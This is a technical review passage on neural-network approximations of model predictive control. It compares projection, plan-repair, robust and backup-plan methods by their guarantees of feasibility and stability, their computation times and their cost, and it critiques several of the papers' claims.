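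Chen and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. For the double integrator, they compared it with an actor-critic method based on A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The actor-critic method trains the same control network, but it estimates the advantage with a second network, which has three hidden layers of 64 units, instead of computing it from the model.

The model-based method levelled off after 1,000 iterations, with a mean cost 0.09 units higher than that of MPC. The actor-critic method needed 3,000 iterations to level off, and its mean cost was 5.35 units higher than that of MPC.

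The difference is large, and it makes sense to use an accurate model when one is available. But the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the model, because the paper doesn't say whether the actor-critic method also started from projected LQR or lengthened its horizon in stages. The number of iterations is also a poor measure of computation when one method simulates two whole trajectories for every sample.

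The trained network's regions resemble the optimal partition in general shape. The network leaves out many of the regions at the edges, where the optimal input is at its limit, and adds a few boundaries across the large central region, where the optimal law has a single formula. Neither difference has much effect on the cost. This supports the earlier suspicion that the number of regions is a poor guide to how large the network must be.

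### Results on the four-state system

The four-state system comes from Jones and Morari's 2010 paper. Neither of its two inputs acts directly on the fourth state, which must stay within ±0.5. The fourth state's next value is half the sum of the first, third and fourth states, so the controller must also keep that sum between −1 and 1. As a result, the first state cannot exceed 2.5 in C, although its stated limit is 6.

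Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 random states from C and compared the cost of each controller with that of implicit MPC. The neural controller had three hidden layers of 16 units. Besides the actor-critic method, they tested projected LQR without learning and the wavelet method, the sparse-grid approximation from 2011.

| Controller | Failures | Average excess cost | Standard deviation across states | Maximum excess cost |
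|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0 | 1.7% | 1.4 | 10.5% |
| Projected LQR | 0 | 2.4% | 5.6 | 55.9% |
| Actor-critic | 0 | 8.4% | 9.5 | 89.8% |
| Wavelet method | 8.3% | 15.7% | 25.6 | 157.9% |

Projected LQR is the most informative comparison. It needs no training, never fails, and has an average cost only 2.4 per cent higher than that of MPC. Learning reduces this average excess by 0.7 percentage points, but it cuts the largest error from 55.9 to 10.5 per cent. This is probably because LQR ignores the limits, and the projection changes its output only when the next state would leave C. This adds little to the cost from most states, but from some it is better to start adjusting several steps before a limit, as MPC does, and the network seems to have learned some of this. Chen and colleagues found the largest improvements at states where even the optimal controller has a high cost.

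A designer who has already computed C should therefore try projected LQR first. If its worst cases are acceptable, a network may be unnecessary. Training can also worsen performance. The actor-critic controller stays within every limit, but its average control cost is 8.4 per cent higher than MPC's. Chen and colleagues describe its performance as similar to that of projected LQR, but this is inconsistent with the figures in their table.

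The wavelet method's failures can't be compared directly with the other three controllers' results, because only those three used the projection. The wavelet method's grid has corners where the MPC problem has no solution, so Chen and colleagues gave it soft constraints, which a controller can violate for a penalty. It failed to find a feasible trajectory from 83 of the 1,000 states, and its cost figures cover only the other 917. With the same projection, it would also have had no failures, though its cost might still have been high.

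Chen and colleagues also didn't include a network trained by imitation in the comparison. They thought imitation might work well for linear systems and avoided it because of nonlinear ones, but both of their test systems are linear. The experiments therefore give no evidence that reinforcement learning produces a better controller than imitation.

### Speed, repeatability and guarantees

Although speed is the motive for the method, the paper reports no computation times. Chen and colleagues say they did not try to optimise speed in training or in operation. Evaluating the network takes little computation, but the controller also has to run the projection. Members of the team measured operating speed in 2022, for a different design.

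The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs. The standard deviations in the table describe variation across test states for one trained controller. Reinforcement learning results can vary quite a lot with the random starting weights, and the failed runs that Markgraf and colleagues saw are a reason to train several networks and test each one.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no bound on suboptimality. The maximum of 10.5 per cent is only the largest error among 1,000 samples. If the states were drawn uniformly from C, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error exceeds this value in at most 0.3 per cent of C by volume, but the samples give no upper limit on the error in that part of C.

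The method doesn't guarantee stability, and the four-state experiment is also a weak test of it because that system's state decays to zero even without control.

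## How later research used and changed the method

The 2018 controller guarantees recursive feasibility but not stability, and it needs the invariant set C, which is hard to compute for large systems. Most later methods don't need C, and several also guarantee stability. But these later methods need an optimiser during operation, wider safety margins or millions of solved examples.

### Repairing a whole plan

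Four of the seven authors, including Morari, published a successor with Tianyu Wang in 2022. It replaces C with a terminal set in which LQR respects every limit. Standard software can compute this set even for large systems. The new network outputs a plan of N steps instead of a single command.

If a plan respects every limit and ends in the terminal set, the current state is in C, because LQR can take over where the plan ends. The controller can therefore check safety at each state it visits without a description of C. However, this check works only from states that can reach the terminal set in N steps, and this region may be smaller than C.

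The network's plan may break some limits, so a solver repairs it during operation. The solver uses a primal active-set method, which keeps and updates a list of the inequalities assumed to hold with equality. It first finds a plan that meets every limit, then improves the plan's objective value step by step without breaking any. Every plan from then on is usable, so the solver can stop before it reaches the optimum.

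Chen and colleagues stop it when the plan's excess cost over the optimum is at most xᵀMx, the price of the current state. This gives stability by the same argument as for ordinary MPC, with one extra term. Let V(x) be the optimal cost from x, e the excess cost of the chosen plan, u its first input and x⁺ the next state. Extending the rest of the plan by one LQR step then gives

V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) + e − xᵀMx − uᵀRu

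The optimal cost therefore still falls at every step if e is smaller than xᵀMx.

The theorem in the paper also allows e to equal xᵀMx, which makes the condition slightly too weak. Take the system x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), with a cost of x² + u² per step and no constraints nearby. A plan that applies zero input for one step and then follows the optimal inputs costs exactly x² more than the optimum, so it meets the condition. But the controller applies only the first input of each plan, so the state stays where it is. If the controller uses the same plan at every step, the state never moves. A solver is unlikely to stop exactly at this boundary, but requiring e ≤ 0.9 xᵀMx would rule the problem out.

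The controller doesn't know the optimal cost, so it uses the duality gap as an upper bound on e. It weights each constraint violation by a multiplier and finds the lowest possible value of the control cost plus the weighted violations. This minimum is no higher than the optimal cost as long as the multipliers on the inequality constraints are non-negative. The duality gap is the plan's cost minus this minimum, so it is at least e.

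The training loss uses such prices too. For each solved MPC problem, it compares the network's plan z with the optimal plan z* by their Lagrangians, meaning their costs plus the violations at the optimal prices. Chen and colleagues chose this loss to make training account for the constraints. However, z* minimises the Lagrangian at these prices, so the difference simplifies to

(z − z*)ᵀ H (z − z*)

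where H contains only the cost matrices. The prices cancel out. The loss is the square of this expression, so the method is imitation learning with errors weighted by the control cost, and a designer can leave the prices out of the training data.

### What the repair costs

The largest test was a chain of oscillating masses with 36 states, 9 inputs and a horizon of 50, which gives 2,250 variables. Only 0.4 per cent of randomly chosen states allowed a feasible plan, and Chen and colleagues estimated that collecting a million training examples by random sampling would take 2.5 years. They instead took small steps outward from states already known to be feasible, and collected 1.7 million examples in 5.2 hours. Training a network with about 1.7 million parameters took another 20 hours.

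The solver needed 1,611.7 iterations on average when it started from scratch and continued to the optimum. Stopping early reduced this to 1,262.1, starting from the network's plan reduced it to 400.4, and doing both reduced it to 27.8.

However, a solver that starts from scratch is a weak benchmark, because a running controller can reuse its solution from the previous time step. The table compares the two starting points over 128 simulated runs. The solver times are averages and exclude the 11 or 12 milliseconds that the network takes at each state.

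| Starting point | Solver stops when | First state | Each later state | Whole run | Excess cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Stability condition holds | 29 ms | 15 ms | 664 ms | 8.8% |
| Previous solution | Stability condition holds | 447 ms | 41 ms | 1,311 ms | 0.6% |
| Network | Duality gap is below 0.1 | 114 ms | 88 ms | 2,185 ms | 0.0% |
| Previous solution | Duality gap is below 0.1 | 543 ms | 69 ms | 1,962 ms | 0.0% |

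The network halves the total time compared with the best benchmark, but its control cost is 8.8 per cent above the optimum, compared with 0.6 per cent for the benchmark. When both versions run until they are practically optimal, the network version is about 10 per cent slower. Much of the time saving comes from the first state, where there is no previous solution to reuse. The network is therefore most useful when a controller must start quickly from an unfamiliar state and can accept a somewhat higher control cost.

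The successor also still uses an optimiser, which the original method was meant to remove. Its running time varies from state to state. The worst test state needed 391 iterations, 14 times the average, so a designer whose controller must meet a hard deadline has to plan for such cases.

### Keeping the projection

Other researchers kept the projection and changed other parts of the method. In *On Training and Evaluation of Neural Network Approaches for Model Predictive Control*, Winqvist, Venkitaraman and Wahlberg (2020) compared a plain network, a network with the projection as its last layer, and a network that adds an LQR command to its output before the projection. All three had two hidden layers of 8 units and were trained to imitate MPC. The test systems were a double integrator and the four-state system from the 2018 paper.

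The study by Winqvist and colleagues includes no controller trained by reinforcement learning, so it doesn't supply the comparison with imitation learning that the 2018 paper lacks. Winqvist and colleagues present their results as plots and don't name a best design. They conclude only that there is a trade-off between the amount of training data and the accuracy of the approximation.

They also write that the projection guarantees asymptotic stability as well as recursive feasibility. The cart that stays at rest at position 3 is a counterexample to the stability claim. They added the LQR command as a safeguard against unstable behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee stability either, because the network's output can cancel it.

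The 2018 paper's sampler needs correction before reuse. It is meant to draw states uniformly from C by moving a random distance in a random direction. The printed algorithm measures the available distance only forwards from the current point, but uniform sampling requires measuring it in both directions. On an interval, the printed version would concentrate samples near the two ends.

### Designing for the network's error

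Another approach designs the MPC to tolerate the network's errors instead of correcting its commands. The designer chooses the largest permitted error and formulates a robust MPC problem whose plans stay far enough from the limits to absorb an error of that size at every step. If the network's commands never differ from this controller's by more than the permitted error, the system respects its limits and converges to a region around the target. This approach needs neither C nor an optimiser during operation, but the designer has to show that the network is accurate enough.

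*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* provides its guarantees statistically. It tests the method on a chemical reactor with two states and a coolant flow between 0 and 2. The permitted error in the coolant flow was 0.0051, about a quarter of one per cent of the range, which is demanding but achievable. An earlier robust design would have permitted an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹.

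Hertneck and colleagues trained the network on 1.6 million solved problems and then simulated it from 34,980 random starting states. In 99.87 per cent of the runs, the error stayed within the bound until the system reached the terminal set. To turn this into a guarantee, they used Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts a margin of

√(ln(2/δ) / 2p)

for p runs and a confidence level of 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01 the margin is 0.87 percentage points. They therefore concluded, with 99 per cent confidence, that the controller is stable and respects the limits from at least 99 per cent of starting states. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The resulting network computes a command in 3 milliseconds, whereas solving the robust MPC problem takes 0.71 seconds.

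The stated confidence is probably slightly too high. The procedure adds runs and repeats the check until the network passes, but Hoeffding's inequality requires the number of runs to be fixed in advance. Repeated checks give an inadequate network more chances to pass. A single test on a fixed number of new runs would avoid this.

A statistical guarantee also leaves up to 1 per cent of starting states uncovered. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace it with a deterministic condition. Suppose that the network's error is at most ε₀ at every training state, and that the MPC command and the network's output change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance between states. The error is then at most ε at any state within a distance of

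(ε − ε₀) / (L₁ + L₂)

from a training state. If the training states are this close together everywhere, the bound holds everywhere.

They tested this on a reactor with four states. With ε = 0.05, ε₀ = 0.01, L₁ = 3.15 and L₂ = 3.5, every state had to be within 0.006 of a training state, which required solving 6.4 million problems. Halving that distance would require about 16 times as many problems. The network reduced the average computing time from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds, and its largest error in 16,000 test evaluations was 0.00086, far below the permitted 0.05. The condition is very conservative, and it requires too many examples to be practical for systems with many states.

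The bound is also less certain than the word "certified" suggests. Alsmeier and colleagues enforced L₂ by rescaling the network's weights during training, but they estimated L₁ from the slope of the MPC law at 10,000 points, so the bound may fail if the law is steeper between those points. They also acknowledge that a nearby training state helps only if the MPC law varies smoothly between it and the current state. These weaknesses matter less for the linear problems of the 2018 paper, where the MPC law is continuous and the slope of its steepest affine piece is a valid L₁.

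The safety margins also narrow the range of states that a plan can use. In a second example, a drone that moves vertically, Alsmeier and colleagues allowed an error of 3 newtons in a thrust that ranges from −30 to 30 newtons. Near the end of a 30-step plan, the margins reduced the usable range of altitude by 31 per cent and that of velocity by 37 per cent.

### Checking a network after training

A designer can also train a network first and test it for stability afterwards. *Reliably-Stabilizing Piecewise-Affine Neural Network Controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2023) gives such a test for networks that approximate explicit MPC. According to *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026), the test uses the largest difference between the network and the MPC law, and the largest rate at which that difference changes with the state.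 Mixed-integer programming can compute both exactly.

A bound on the error alone shows only that the system comes close to the target. If the network agrees with MPC at the target, a bound on how fast the error changes means that the error shrinks as the system approaches, so the system can converge to the target. Computing these bounds covers every state in the region, which sampling can't do, but it can become very slow for large networks. If the network fails this check, the designer has to train another one, whereas the 2018 projection keeps any network within the limits.

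Morari helped develop a different kind of check, Reach-SDP (2020). It uses semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation, to compute regions that contain every state the controlled system can reach after a given number of steps. If these regions stay within the limits, so does the system, but if they don't, the result is inconclusive because the regions may include states the system never reaches.

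Wang and colleagues place the 2018 paper among projection methods that ensure recursive feasibility but don't establish stability. They say the 2022 successor keeps MPC's stability guarantee, but note that solving an optimization problem during operation may limit the gain in speed. Their own stability condition extends the successor's to nonlinear systems. It allows an excess cost of at most η‖x‖² + β, where η must be strictly smaller than a constant q such that every step from x has a cost of at least q‖x‖². The strict inequality excludes the controller that waits forever. If β is zero, the system converges to the target. Otherwise, it converges to a region whose size depends on β.

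Wang and colleagues tested the approach on two connected water tanks. The network's plans respected all the limits from only 38.56 per cent of starting states. Up to ten rounds of correction, each solving a quadratic program with linearised dynamics, raised this to 99.92 per cent. The corrected controller took 1.33 milliseconds on average, compared with 140 milliseconds for a general-purpose nonlinear solver. The feasibility figures come from the same states they used for training, so new states might give worse results.

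Their bound on the excess cost relies on sampling. They divide the region of starting states into pieces, and have 99 per cent confidence that the bound holds for at least 95 per cent of the states in each piece. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove stability, because the theorem requires the bound to hold at every state.

### Keeping a backup plan

A controller can guarantee stability without solving any optimisation problem during operation if it always has a safe plan in reserve. Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, build on a filter of this kind by Hose and colleagues. At each step, the filter does the following:

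1. Take the plan from the previous step, remove the input already applied and add one step of the terminal controller. This is the backup.
2. Simulate the network's new plan and check that it respects every limit and ends in the terminal set.
3. Use the new plan if it passes and its cost exceeds the backup's by no more than a small tolerance. Otherwise use the backup.

The backup is always a permitted plan, so recursive feasibility holds for any network, as it does with the 2018 projection. Convergence also holds, because the tolerance is at most a fixed fraction, below one, of the previous step's cost, so the total cost of the chosen plan falls at every step. Without the tolerance, the filter would reject good plans near the target over tiny differences in cost, since both costs are almost zero there.

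As in the 2018 method, the network learns from the model and the control cost, without MPC solutions to imitate. Clement and colleagues simulate the network's plans with the known dynamics and adjust the network to reduce the plans' cost and any constraint violations. They also penalise plans that the filter is likely to reject. Training each network took 0.2 to 1.7 hours on a graphics processor, whereas Hose and colleagues needed about 36 hours per test system and millions of solved examples. Clement and colleagues still used the solver to select starting states from which a feasible plan exists.

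The filter accepted between 97.2 and 99.1 per cent of the network's plans for a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle avoiding obstacles and a robot arm. The average cost was within 0.3 per cent of nonlinear MPC's on the runs that both controllers completed.

The controller needs a feasible plan to start with, and its guarantee assumes an exact model. If a disturbance moves the system away from the predicted state, the stored backup plan no longer starts from the system's actual state and may not keep the system within its limits.
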